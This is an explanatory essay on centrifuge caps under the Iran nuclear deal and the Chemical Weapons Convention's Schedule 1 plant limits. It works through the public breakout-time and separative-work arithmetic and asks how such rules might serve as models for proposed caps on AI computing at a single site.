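# Centrifuge limits and facility restrictions in nuclear and chemical agreements as precedents for AI site caps

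## What a facility limit restricts in enrichment, chemistry and AI computing

A facility limit is a rule in an international agreement that restricts how much sensitive equipment a country may run, where it may run it, or what it may do with it. Such limits suit technology with both civilian and military uses because they let the country keep some of it. The two best-known examples are in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of 2015 (the JCPOA, or Iran nuclear deal) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997. Under the JCPOA, Iran agreed to cap its uranium centrifuges and confine enrichment to one site in exchange for sanctions relief. The CWC bans chemical weapons but lets each member state make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals, mostly at a single small plant.

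Some researchers want a similar rule for artificial intelligence, called an AI site cap, that would limit the computing power an operator may install or use at one location. No international agreement contains one. How far the nuclear and chemical rules can serve as models depends mainly on how easily an operator can switch the equipment from permitted to forbidden work, and whether an inspector would notice.

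### Centrifuges and cascades

Mined uranium is a mix of two isotopes, forms of the same element with slightly different weights. Only 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Nearly all commercial reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, according to the US Office of Nuclear Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Weapon designers want more than 90 percent, and the physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), gives 93 percent as the level often cited as ideal.

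A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a rotor that turns at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more. Molecules containing uranium-238 are slightly heavier, so they concentrate near the wall and leave the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Two streams leave the machine continuously, one slightly enriched and one slightly depleted. The gain per machine is small because the two isotopes differ in weight by only about 1 percent.

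Plants therefore pipe many centrifuges together into a cascade. Barzashka and Oelrich describe the layout in *Enrichment Cascades*. Machines connected in parallel form a stage. They all receive the same gas, and adding machines lets the stage handle more material. The stages are connected in series, each passing its enriched gas to the next, and adding stages raises the final concentration of uranium-235. Almost every cascade also sends depleted gas back to an earlier stage to recover more of the uranium-235. Most cascades have fewer machines per stage towards the two ends.

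A centrifuge of this design can enrich uranium for either reactor fuel or weapons. According to *Gas Centrifuge Technology*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), fuel and weapons cascades differ in how the operator connects the machines. To produce weapons-grade uranium, an operator can change the piping or run the enriched product through the existing cascade again.

The arithmetic makes the problem worse than it sounds. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of feed at concentration f into P kilograms of product at concentration p, and leaves T kilograms of waste at concentration t. Because no uranium disappears, F = P(p − t)/(f − t) and T = F − P. The effort is then

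SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)).

Only the quantities and concentrations enter the formula, so the answer is the same for any enrichment technology. With natural uranium as feed and 0.3 percent uranium-235 left in the waste, a kilogram of 5 percent reactor fuel takes about 7.3 SWU and a kilogram of 93 percent uranium takes 202. That looks like a wide gap between fuel and bombs, but the fuel also contains much more uranium. Holdren's figures, set out for a single kilogram of weapons-grade material, show how the effort falls along the way:

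| Share of uranium-235 | Uranium still in process | Work done so far | Portion of the total work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7% (natural) | 232 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| 5% (reactor fuel) | 19.7 kg | 144 SWU | 71% |
| 60% | 1.55 kg | 197 SWU | 97% |
| 93% (weapons grade) | 1 kg | 202 SWU | 100% |

The early steps of enrichment take the most work because the plant has to push so much uranium-238 through its machines. By the time the uranium reaches 5 percent, the plant has discarded more than nine-tenths of the original material. A country that holds a stock of ordinary reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment work for a bomb, which is why negotiators worry about breakout time, the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so.

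The number of centrifuges is a poor measure of enrichment capacity unless the model is also known. One large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year, which some 2,900 modern commercial centrifuges can supply at 50 SWU each. By Holdren's numbers, the same machines could instead enrich enough uranium each year for about 15 simple gun-type bombs, or about 30 of the more efficient implosion type. Iran's oldest model produces only 0.8 to 1 SWU a year, and its newest 6 to 10. Before the US strikes of June 2025, Iran had an estimated 20,000 to 22,000 centrifuges, but their combined capacity was less than that of the 2,900 commercial machines.

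The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Its inspectors audit records, measure nuclear material and use seals and cameras to check that governments do not divert the material to weapons. Under the JCPOA they also monitored Iran's centrifuges.

### The three chemical schedules

Chemistry has no equivalent of the centrifuge, a single specialised machine that an inspector can look for. Chemists can make a nerve agent in fairly ordinary reaction vessels, so the CWC starts from the substances, which it sorts into three lists, called schedules, by the danger they pose and how much civilian industry depends on them. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sets out the criteria, and the OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024) gives examples.

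Schedule 1 covers chemicals that states have made or used as weapons, their close relatives, and precursors, the ingredients that a chemist can turn into one of these chemicals in a single step. Chemicals on this list have little or no civilian use. They include sarin, VX, sulfur mustard and two natural poisons, ricin from castor beans and saxitoxin from algae.

Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. A typical example is thiodiglycol, a precursor to sulfur mustard that manufacturers also use in inks, dyes and plastics. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk. These include phosgene, a choking agent used to make plastics and pharmaceuticals, and triethanolamine, an ingredient of personal care products that is also a precursor to one of the nitrogen mustards.

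The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention list the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors must check. They do not define what counts as a chemical weapon, so a government cannot evade the ban by using an unlisted poison.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows states to produce Schedule 1 chemicals, including sarin, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The protective purpose is the easiest to understand, because a laboratory cannot show that a detector or an antidote works against an agent it has never handled. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) says in *The Truth About Porton Down* that its staff make very small quantities of chemical and biological agents to develop medical countermeasures and to test systems.

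Doctors use chlormethine, a nitrogen mustard and therefore a Schedule 1 chemical, against cancer because it damages the DNA of fast-dividing cells. *Clinical outcomes of chlormethine gel in mycosis fungoides affecting “sensitive” areas* (Tavoletti, Avallone and colleagues, 2025) notes that international guidelines recommend the gel as a first-line treatment for the early stages of mycosis fungoides, a lymphoma of the skin. Saxitoxin, another Schedule 1 chemical, is used to test for shellfish poisoning. Britain exempts both uses from licensing under conditions set out in the UK National Authority's *CWC Schedule 1 Licensing Regime* (2025), but anyone who produces a Schedule 1 chemical needs a licence. In 2025 the British government licensed only 11 organisations to work with Schedule 1 chemicals for pharmaceutical, medical or research purposes, and only 2 of them could produce any, according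 to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the CWC for its 193 member states. Its inspectors visit military and industrial sites to check what governments have declared. The OPCW (2025) reported 229 inspections for 2024. Inspectors visited a much larger share of the sites with more dangerous chemicals, going to 11 of the 28 Schedule 1 facilities but only 10 of the 374 Schedule 3 sites open to inspection.

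### AI chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic behind AI models, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Analysts usually measure AI chips against the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. They convert other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing computing power, much as SWU per year puts old and new centrifuges on the same scale.

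One chip is far too slow to train a leading model, so developers join thousands into a cluster. A typical server holds eight chips with very fast links between them, and cables and switches connect the servers. Training takes many thousands of steps. In each step, every chip processes part of the data or part of the model, and the chips then exchange results before the next step. Slow connections leave chips idle, which is the main reason developers have tended to put a large training run in one place. Google, however, trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres.

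Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb for current language models is six operations per parameter for each training token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. A model with 20 billion parameters that trains on 8 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^12), or roughly 10^24 operations.

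The most detailed proposal for an agreement on AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The paper estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

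A training limit restricts the total number of operations that go into one model, while a site cap restricts how many operations a building full of chips can perform each second. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, and a well-run job might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in about a month, while 16 would take about five years. Training at 8-bit precision could roughly halve both times. A site cap therefore makes a large run impractically slow, though still possible in principle, provided that the operator cannot link several capped sites together.

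Chips, like centrifuges, are awkward to limit because the same equipment can serve different purposes. A cluster that trains a new model can also run existing models for customers, which engineers call inference. Switching between the two requires only a change of software, whereas reconfiguring centrifuges can require new piping. Scher and colleagues therefore treat determining whether a set of chips is doing training or inference as the starting point of chip monitoring.

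The resemblance is limited because the work needed for a given result is constant in enrichment but not in AI. Thermodynamics dictates that a kilogram of 93 percent uranium will take 202 SWU from the same feed in fifty years, as it does now. Better algorithms and data steadily reduce the number of operations needed for a given AI ability, so a cap that is safe when governments sign it may be too loose a few years later. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA, would let that agency lower the computation cap as algorithms improve.

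### Four kinds of limit

Agreements restrict facilities in four main ways, and a single treaty can use several of them at once.

A limit on the number of machines, such as the JCPOA's cap on Iran's centrifuges, is the simplest to state, and inspectors could check that cap by counting. Such a limit weakens as machines improve, since one modern commercial centrifuge enriches as much uranium as fifty or more of Iran's oldest. Negotiators therefore have to name the permitted model or count in a standard unit.

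A location limit confines an activity to named places, as the JCPOA did with enrichment. Inspectors can identify a violation more easily, because a single centrifuge enriching uranium anywhere else is enough, regardless of the total number. The limit does not by itself restrict what happens at the permitted sites or reveal hidden ones.

A limit on plant size restricts the capacity of the equipment. The CWC's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres at the single small-scale facility where a state makes its Schedule 1 chemicals. Inspectors verify the vessels on their initial visit. Such a limit slows a cheat down even when no inspector is present, which is a considerable advantage over a promise about behaviour.

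Some limits restrict what a plant may do, such as the CWC rule that Schedule 1 chemicals may serve only research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. These are the hardest to check because a vessel or chip looks the same when its owner breaks the rule. Inspectors need records, on-site instruments or frequent visits, and a violation can begin within hours of their leaving. Many agreements also limit stocks of the material itself, wherever they are held, as the CWC does by limiting each country to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals.

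AI proposals mix these types. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility, which combines a count of machines with a rule about location. Clusters inside monitored facilities could be much larger, but the agreement would limit activity there. Operators could run existing models but not train new ones above the threshold.

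## Iran's limits on centrifuges and enrichment sites

The negotiators of the JCPOA combined several kinds of limit and chose the numbers to ensure a breakout time of at least a year. Iran concluded the deal in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The talks built on an interim agreement of November 2013, under which Iran froze many parts of its nuclear programme in exchange for some relief from sanctions (Kerr and Garcia, *Iran*, 2015). Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist who was then US energy secretary, negotiated the technical terms. At a briefing in April 2015, he called the one-year breakout time "an absolute, unshakeable requirement" (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest*, 2015). The size of the uranium stock and the number of centrifuges could change slightly as long as that requirement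 was met.

The parties wrote into the deal that its terms set no precedent for other states, and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which endorsed the deal, repeats this. So no government can cite Iran's limits as binding on anyone else, but other agreements could still borrow their technical design.

### What Iran had and what it kept

In February 2007 Iran had 656 centrifuges at its main plant at Natanz and was not yet feeding uranium into them. By August 2012 it was feeding uranium into 9,156, according to IAEA counts compiled in *Iran's Nuclear Potential before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2015). Three years later the number being fed was the same, but the plant also held 6,264 idle IR-1s, Iran's oldest model, and 1,008 of the more productive IR-2m, which Iran had installed but not yet used to enrich uranium. A second plant, Fordow,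 had about 2,700 centrifuges, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank. The centrifuges at the two plants make up the total of about 19,000 given in the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the outline that the negotiators settled in April 2015.

The deal left Iran with 6,104 installed centrifuges, all IR-1s, and allowed 5,060 of them to enrich uranium. Those 5,060 were about a quarter of the 19,000 installed before the deal, but more than half of those that had been enriching at Natanz. Both comparisons are fair because the idle machines enriched no uranium in 2015, but Iran could have switched them on in a rush for a bomb.

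The technical rules are in *Annex I* to the deal, which the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic arm, published. Its time limits run from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016. By then, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the IAEA had certified that Iran had removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and got rid of 98 percent of its uranium stock. The main limits on enrichment were these:

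| Limit | Duration | Due to end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 5,060 IR-1s enriching, in no more than 30 cascades | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Newer centrifuges in small tests only, with no enriched uranium kept | 10 years | January 2026 |
| No work on other enrichment methods, such as lasers | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Stock of no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67 percent, or the equivalent | 15 years | January 2031 |
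| All enrichment at Natanz | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No uranium and no more than 1,044 IR-1s at Fordow | 15 years | January 2031 |

Uranium enriched to 3.67 percent can fuel ordinary power reactors. The 300 kg stock limit applied to uranium hexafluoride, which is about one-third fluorine by weight, so it allowed Iran only 203 kg of uranium, including 7.4 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA estimates that 25 kg of uranium-235 is roughly enough for one weapon. Before the deal, Iran held about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium.

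Iran had to work constantly to stay within 300 kg while running 5,060 centrifuges, as David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, told the US Senate. Albright (2015) estimated in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)* that the permitted machines would produce about 100 kg of the gas a month, a third of the allowance. Iran would have to sell the surplus abroad in return for natural uranium, dilute it back to the natural level or stop enriching for a while. He thought a pause made the most sense because Iran would not need the material for years. Russia was already supplying all the fuel for the country's only power reactor, at Bushehr.

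The stock rule also exempted some fuel. Fuel assemblies supplied by Russia did not count towards the 300 kg, and fuel made in Iran could be exempt if a working group of the parties agreed that it could not readily be turned back into gas. Albright wanted the United States to refuse nearly all such requests because he thought fresh low-enriched uranium was easy to convert.

The research limits were meant to delay when Iran could install better machines in bulk. For ten years Iran could test only four newer centrifuge models with uranium. It could run one IR-5, and it could run IR-4s singly or in a cascade of up to ten. It could test its most promising designs, the IR-6 and IR-8, in small groups, which could grow to 30 machines only from mid-2024. Iran also had to dismantle the two full test cascades it had been running before the deal, one of 164 IR-2ms and one of 164 IR-4s.

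Iran had to weld the pipes of its IR-6 and IR-8 test cascades so that the enriched and depleted streams recombined. Its engineers could measure how well a machine separated the isotopes, but the cascade's output was natural uranium. Iran needed approval from the Joint Commission, the committee of the deal's parties, to take any new design beyond computer simulation. From January 2024, Iran could build up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, at first without rotors, the spinning tubes that separate the isotopes.

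### Natanz and Fordow

Natanz has a large production plant and a smaller pilot plant for research. It was to be Iran's only uranium enrichment site for 15 years. Annex I also restricted the installation of gas centrifuges for any purpose, including work without uranium, to named locations.

The rule was this strict largely because of Fordow, Iran's second enrichment plant, built inside a mountain near Qom. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was secretly building the plant, which Iran had disclosed to the IAEA only a few days earlier. Iran argued that it had to notify the agency only shortly before uranium arrived at a new plant, while the IAEA held that Iran should have reported the project when it decided to build. Under the JCPOA, Iran committed to giving early notice of new construction, which settled the dispute for the future.

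Fordow was poorly suited to a civilian programme. Lincy and Milhollin estimate that the Bushehr reactor needs about 100,000 SWU of enrichment a year, and that 2,700 IR-1 centrifuges supply only about 2,300. But if Iran fed the same centrifuges a large stock of reactor-grade uranium, they could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about eight months.

The centrifuge halls at Fordow lie under about 80 metres of rock, far deeper than those at Natanz, and in 2015 only the United States had a conventional bomb that might reach them. Breakout time is useful because it gives other governments time to act, and the United States and Israel held air strikes in reserve as one option. A year's warning is less useful if the plant can survive those strikes.

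Iran refused to close any of its nuclear sites, so the negotiators settled for stopping uranium enrichment at its Fordow plant. Iran stripped one wing of its centrifuges, pipes and electrical equipment, down to the blocks on which the machines had stood. In the other wing it removed two cascades and kept six, with 174 machines each. Iran and Russia were to convert two of the six, which had never held uranium gas, to produce stable isotopes, non-radioactive forms of elements with uses in medicine and industry. Two more cascades stopped at once, and the last two were to spin without uranium until the conversion was complete.

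Iran also removed the pipes that had let it feed uranium enriched in one cascade into another for further enrichment. The IAEA could visit Fordow daily, and it measured the traces of uranium left by earlier work so that it could recognise any new ones.

Limits on enrichment sites work only for sites that inspectors can find. In November 2026, the IAEA did not know exactly where an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan was, or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

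### Where the one-year figure comes from

Moniz told reporters that the number of centrifuges, the size of the uranium stockpile and its enrichment level together determined the one-year breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Anyone can check this with the formula for separative work.

The SWU formula is based on an idea of the physicist Paul Dirac, who worked on the problem in 1941. The rise in concentration is a bad measure of a centrifuge's capacity, because a centrifuge filled with a single pure isotope separates nothing however fast it spins. Dirac instead gave each quantity of gas a value, equal to its mass multiplied by a function of its concentration, and defined the centrifuge's work as the value it adds. This function, V(x) in the SWU formula, is zero for an even mixture and rises towards either pure isotope. The Federation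 of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* notes that the value is closely related to entropy, a measure of disorder.

Four values are enough for the calculation:

- V(0.9) = 1.7578, for weapons-grade uranium
- V(0.0367) = 3.0277, for the permitted stock
- V(0.00711) = 4.8689, for natural uranium
- V(0.003) = 5.7713, for waste with 0.3 percent uranium-235

Suppose Iran wants 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90 percent. It needs 25/0.9, or 27.8 kg of uranium. The quickest start is the permitted stock of 203 kg at 3.67 percent. Solving the mass balance for the product P gives

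P = 202.8 × (0.0367 − 0.003)/(0.9 − 0.003) = 7.6 kg.

The other 195.2 kg is waste. The work for this step is

7.6 × 1.7578 + 195.2 × 5.7713 − 202.8 × 3.0277 ≈ 526 SWU.

The stock has now run out with 20.2 kg still to make, and Iran has to make the rest from natural uranium. The same balance gives 4,400 kg of feed and 4,379 kg of waste, and the work is

20.2 × 1.7578 + 4,379.4 × 5.7713 − 4,399.6 × 4.8689 ≈ 3,889 SWU.

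The total is about 4,415 SWU. If each IR-1 centrifuge produces 0.85 SWU a year, 5,060 of them produce 4,301 SWU a year, so reaching that total takes slightly more than twelve months.

The result changes by a month or two depending on the assumptions. Lincy and Milhollin calculated from production data that Iran's IR-1s had averaged 0.79 SWU a year, which would lengthen the time to thirteen months. At 1 SWU a year, the top of the usual range, the time falls to ten and a half months. Leaving more uranium-235 in the waste, 0.4 percent, would cut the work to about 3,940 SWU and the time to eleven months, but Iran would need 5.9 tonnes of natural uranium instead of 4.4.

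Other analysts made different assumptions and still estimated close to a year. Lincy and Milhollin assumed a bomb with only 16 kg of finished metal, allowed for a 20 percent loss in processing and ignored the permitted stock. They calculated 4,000 SWU and exactly one year. Assuming a smaller bomb lowers the estimate and ignoring the stock raises it by roughly the same amount, so the estimates agree partly by luck.

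These calculations all assume an ideal cascade. In practice, Iran would have to rearrange machines set up to make reactor fuel, or pass the gas through them in repeated batches. Glaser (2008), in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment*, simulated such routes for a typical first-generation machine. Breakout time also includes only the time needed to produce the enriched gas, not the time to turn it into metal and build a working weapon.

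The calculation also shows how much each limit contributed. The next table keeps the 5,060 IR-1s at 0.85 SWU and changes only the uranium Iran starts with. Where enriched feed is plentiful, the table assumes Iran saves time by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste.

| Enriched uranium at the start | Work needed | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5,360 SWU | 15 months |
| 300 kg of gas at 3.67% (the limit) | 4,415 SWU | 12 months |
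| 1,240 kg of gas at 3.67% | 1,460 SWU | 4 months |
| 300 kg of gas at 20% | 215 SWU | 18 days |

If the deal had capped only centrifuges, Iran could have been four months from having enough material for a bomb, or less than three weeks if it also had a small stock of 20 percent enriched uranium. Iran had enriched to that level before the interim agreement. For conditions before the deal, with 9,000 centrifuges running and plenty of low-enriched uranium gas, the same calculation gives 2.3 months, which is within the White House estimate of two to three months.

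In February 2015, before the negotiations had finished, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* objected to the reliance on a small stock, warning that Iran could stop giving up its surplus. It cited Albright's view that a breakout would probably begin with feigned problems at a conversion plant or delays in shipping, and that the stock would be well over the cap before anyone was sure that a breakout was under way.

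The risk was real but would have grown slowly. If Iran had made excuses while adding 100 kg a month, its stock of enriched uranium would have doubled to 600 kg in three months, reducing the breakout time from twelve months to a little under ten. The breakout time would have fallen to four months only after about nine months of excuses.

### When the machines improve

The cap of 5,060 worked because it applied specifically to IR-1 centrifuges. If the negotiators had written only "5,060 centrifuges", Iran could have switched to more powerful machines without exceeding the cap. Using IAEA data from May 2025, the physicist Rob Goldston calculated that a cascade of 175 IR-6s does 912 separative work units (SWU) a year, or 5.2 per machine. At that rate, 5,060 IR-6s would do 26,300 SWU a year and complete the 4,415 SWU in two months.

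The following table repeats the calculation for other centrifuge models. The IR-2m figure comes from full cascades that Iran ran at Natanz. The IR-8 figure is only an estimate, made by the Institute for Science and International Security in 2016, before the machine had enriched any uranium.

| Model | SWU per machine per year | Breakout time with 5,060 machines | Machines equal to 5,060 IR-1s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
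| IR-1 | 0.85 | 12 months | 5,060 |
| IR-2m | 3.7 | 2.8 months | 1,160 |
| IR-6 | 5.2 | 2 months | 830 |
| IR-8 | 13 (estimate) | 3.5 weeks | 330 |

The negotiators knew this and planned to change the unit. Iran's enrichment plan for the later years was confidential, but the Associated Press obtained it in 2016, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) published its terms. In years 11 to 13, Iran would replace its IR-1s with between 2,500 and 3,500 IR-2ms or IR-4s, depending on the performance the IAEA measured. Iran could have 3,500 machines if each produced 3.6 SWU a year or less, and 2,500 if each produced 5 SWU or more. Between those levels, the number allowed fell as performance rose. The plant would therefore have a capacity of about 12,500 SWU a year, and the parties would adjust the count every eight months if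 the measurements changed.

This limit capped enrichment capacity by allowing fewer centrifuges as the output of each machine rose, but the permitted number stopped falling at 2,500 once output passed 5 SWU a year. With machines that each did 6 SWU a year, Iran could therefore reach 15,000 SWU a year. The Institute for Science and International Security noted that this rewarded Iran for spinning its rotors faster, which was difficult but within its reach.

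The Institute also calculated that by the end of year 13 Iran would have the 12,500 SWU plus one full cascade each of IR-6s and IR-8s, for a total of about 14,600 SWU. That is roughly three times its capacity in the first ten years, and it would cut the breakout time from twelve months to four. The Institute warned that even in the early years the breakout time would be seven months if Iran reinstalled the roughly 1,000 IR-2ms it had in monitored storage.

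The United States and Iran are still arguing about Iran's enrichment capacity. In October 2026, US Vice President JD Vance demanded a "meaningful" reduction in it as a condition for ending the countries' seven-month war. Murphy (2026) wrote in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* that it was not clear exactly what Vance meant.

### The argument over expiry dates

The most serious criticism of the deal in 2015 was that its restrictions would expire. In April BICOM, a British group that promotes understanding of Israel, objected that most of them would lapse after 10 to 15 years and that Iran could then cut its breakout time to almost zero. Supporters of diplomacy had similar worries. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned the negotiators in July, its senior Democrat, Ben Cardin, said that Congress needed to know what would happen after those periods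 ended (Iran Primer, *Kerry, Moniz Testify on Iran Deal*).

Albright made the case in the most detail, although he took no position on whether Congress should support the deal. He accepted that for ten years any serious attempt at a bomb would be slow and at risk of detection. But after year 13 the breakout time would shrink steadily, and after year 15, when the limits on Iran's uranium stockpile and enrichment level also ended, it could fall to days.

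The arithmetic supports him. Iran had said it wanted a capacity of 100,000 SWU a year after year 13. At that capacity, 4,415 SWU would take 16 days. Starting with an unlimited stock of reactor-grade uranium would cut the time to about five days.

Albright's second argument was political. He doubted supporters' assumption that the United States could put as much pressure on Iran in 2025 or 2030 as in 2015. He pointed to North Korea, which ten years after its 1994 agreement had renounced the deal and was building nuclear weapons, while Washington had lost its earlier leverage. He added that ten years of limits was already a retreat, because the European governments that first negotiated with Iran had wanted it to suspend its entire centrifuge programme for a decade.

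The Bipartisan Policy Center objected that stockpiling new machines before the limits ended would give Iran a "surge capacity". Two years of production at the permitted rate would yield 400 IR-6s and 400 IR-8s. If they performed as in the table above, they would add about 7,300 SWU a year, well over the output of all 5,060 IR-1s. To reach that output, Iran would have to fit the missing rotors, which it could not do before year 10, and the untried IR-8 would have to work as well as hoped.

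Moniz denied that the deal really expired. At the April briefing, he called it "a forever agreement, in a certain sense, with different stages". The limits would ease if Iran earned trust, but some inspection rights had no end date, and the IAEA would monitor the supply of uranium from the mines for 25 years. In *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Affairs Committee* (2015), he argued that verification gave the United States "ample time to respond" to a violation and that the deal ruled out no options.

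That was a strong answer for the first ten years, but a weaker one for the period that worried the critics, because inspections can reveal a breakout without slowing it down. Albright expected that after year 15 inspectors would detect an attempt, but probably too late to stop it. Iran might already have produced enough material for its first one or two bombs.

John Kerry, the US secretary of state, defended the deal by telling senators that without it there would be no inspectors and no universal sanctions, and that "we've already seen sanctions don't get them to give up the program", according to Iran Watch's *Secretary of State John Kerry's Testimony on the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2015). He also dismissed as "fantasy" the claim that President Obama had failed to insist on enough restraints, in testimony covered in PBS's *Kerry pushes back against critics of Iran deal* (2015).

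The text of the deal suggests that permanent limits were hard to get because they would have removed much of what Iran was bargaining for. Iran accepted restrictions that no other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty faced. In return, the parties promised to treat its programme like that of any other member without nuclear weapons once Iran had fully carried out the deal.

Kerry's argument and Albright's are compatible, because Iran's breakout time could fall to days around 2031 and the deal could still be the best one available in 2015. The two sides disagreed mostly about whether Iran would be easier or harder to restrain fifteen years later, which calculations of enrichment capacity in SWU could not settle. Their forecasts were never tested, because the deal had broken down long before the first ten-year limits were due to end in January 2026.

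### The argument over Fordow

Critics had expected Fordow to close. President Obama said in December 2013 that Iran did not need "an underground, fortified facility like Fordow" for a peaceful programme. By July 2014 the talks were moving towards converting Fordow, and a senator complained in *Senate Hearing 113-582* that Iran's defiance had led Washington to accept things it would once have thought unacceptable, including "changing their facility, not closing their facility". At the April 2015 briefing a reporter quoted Obama's words to Moniz and asked whether the administration had changed its position.

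Moniz replied that the aim was to ensure Fordow could not serve as a route to a bomb. He said it was "closed down as an enrichment facility" because no enrichment or uranium was allowed inside. He added that foreign scientists working there on medical isotopes and other projects would make it even more transparent.

If Iran had broken the deal and resumed enriching uranium with all 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges left at Fordow, alongside those at Natanz, its breakout time would have dropped from twelve months to about ten. Lincy and Milhollin reached the same figure. The Fordow machines alone, starting from the permitted uranium stock, would have needed about five years.

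The enrichment site inside the mountain at Fordow was the harder problem, and the deal left it in place. A protected hall with power and working cascades is valuable to a country that may later have better centrifuges to install there. Replacing Fordow's remaining centrifuges with the same number of IR-6s would provide about 5,400 separative work units (SWU) a year, enough to produce a bomb's worth of material in ten months without using Natanz. Iran resumed uranium enrichment at Fordow in November 2019, eighteen months after the United States left the deal.

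## The chemical treaty's rule of one small production plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on Schedule 1 chemicals apply to every member state and never expire, whereas the JCPOA's limits applied to one country and most had an end date. The Schedule 1 limits are in Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex. The annexes have the same legal force as the main articles, according to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

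Part VI lets a country make Schedule 1 chemicals at several kinds of site, though writers often summarise it as allowing only one plant. The well-known limits on vessel size apply to just one of those kinds. The limit that covers the whole country is on quantity.

### The one-tonne ceiling

A country may have no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals at any time and may acquire no more than one tonne in any year. The holdings of defence laboratories, universities and drug companies all count. The annual figure is the total the country produced, received from abroad and withdrew from old weapons stocks.

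Both limits are necessary. If the treaty capped only the stock, a country could make a tonne, use it up and make another several times a year. If it capped only the annual amount, a country could build up twenty tonnes in twenty years.

Besides setting the one-tonne ceiling, Part VI limits the types and quantities of chemicals to those that a government can justify for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. A government that kept 900 kg of sarin to test gas masks would be under the ceiling but would still have to justify needing so much.

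The one-tonne ceiling is very low by military standards. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, about 9,000 tonnes each on average, and have since destroyed them. If all 193 members held a full tonne, they would have less than 0.3 percent of the declared amount. States could also keep some of the old stock for permitted work, but they withdrew only 2.9 tonnes in total, according to the OPCW. A terrorist group could still kill a great many people with a tonne of nerve agent.

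A government can stay under a national ceiling only if it knows what every laboratory holds. Britain tracks this through licences, whose holders must report each year what they have made and used. Its Department for Energy Security and Net Zero lists staying under one tonne as the first aim of the licensing system.

### How vessel size limits output

The single small-scale facility is the only plant where a country may make more than 10 kg of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for any permitted purpose. Under Part VI, no reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, all the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the operator may not set up the production lines to run continuously.

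In batch production, workers load the ingredients, wait for the reaction to finish, then empty and clean the vessel before they start again. The yearly output is

output = V × y × n,

where V is the total volume of the vessels, y is the weight of product from each litre of vessel per batch, and n is the number of batches a year. Part VI fixes V at about 500 litres and says nothing about the other two.

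Suppose, for illustration, that each litre yields 0.1 kg of product per batch. Running every vessel once gives 50 kg, so the plant reaches one tonne after 20 rounds. At 200 rounds a year, it would make 10 tonnes. A plant could therefore obey every equipment rule and still exceed the one-tonne ceiling within weeks or months, and only records and inspections would reveal it.

The equipment rules are more useful against a country that wants an arsenal. At 10 tonnes a year, the plant would need about 900 years to make the 9,000 tonnes declared by the average stockpile state. Different assumptions would change this figure, but not enough to affect the conclusion. A government that decided to rearm would have to build or convert another plant, which would take longer than giving new orders at the existing one and give other governments more chances to notice.

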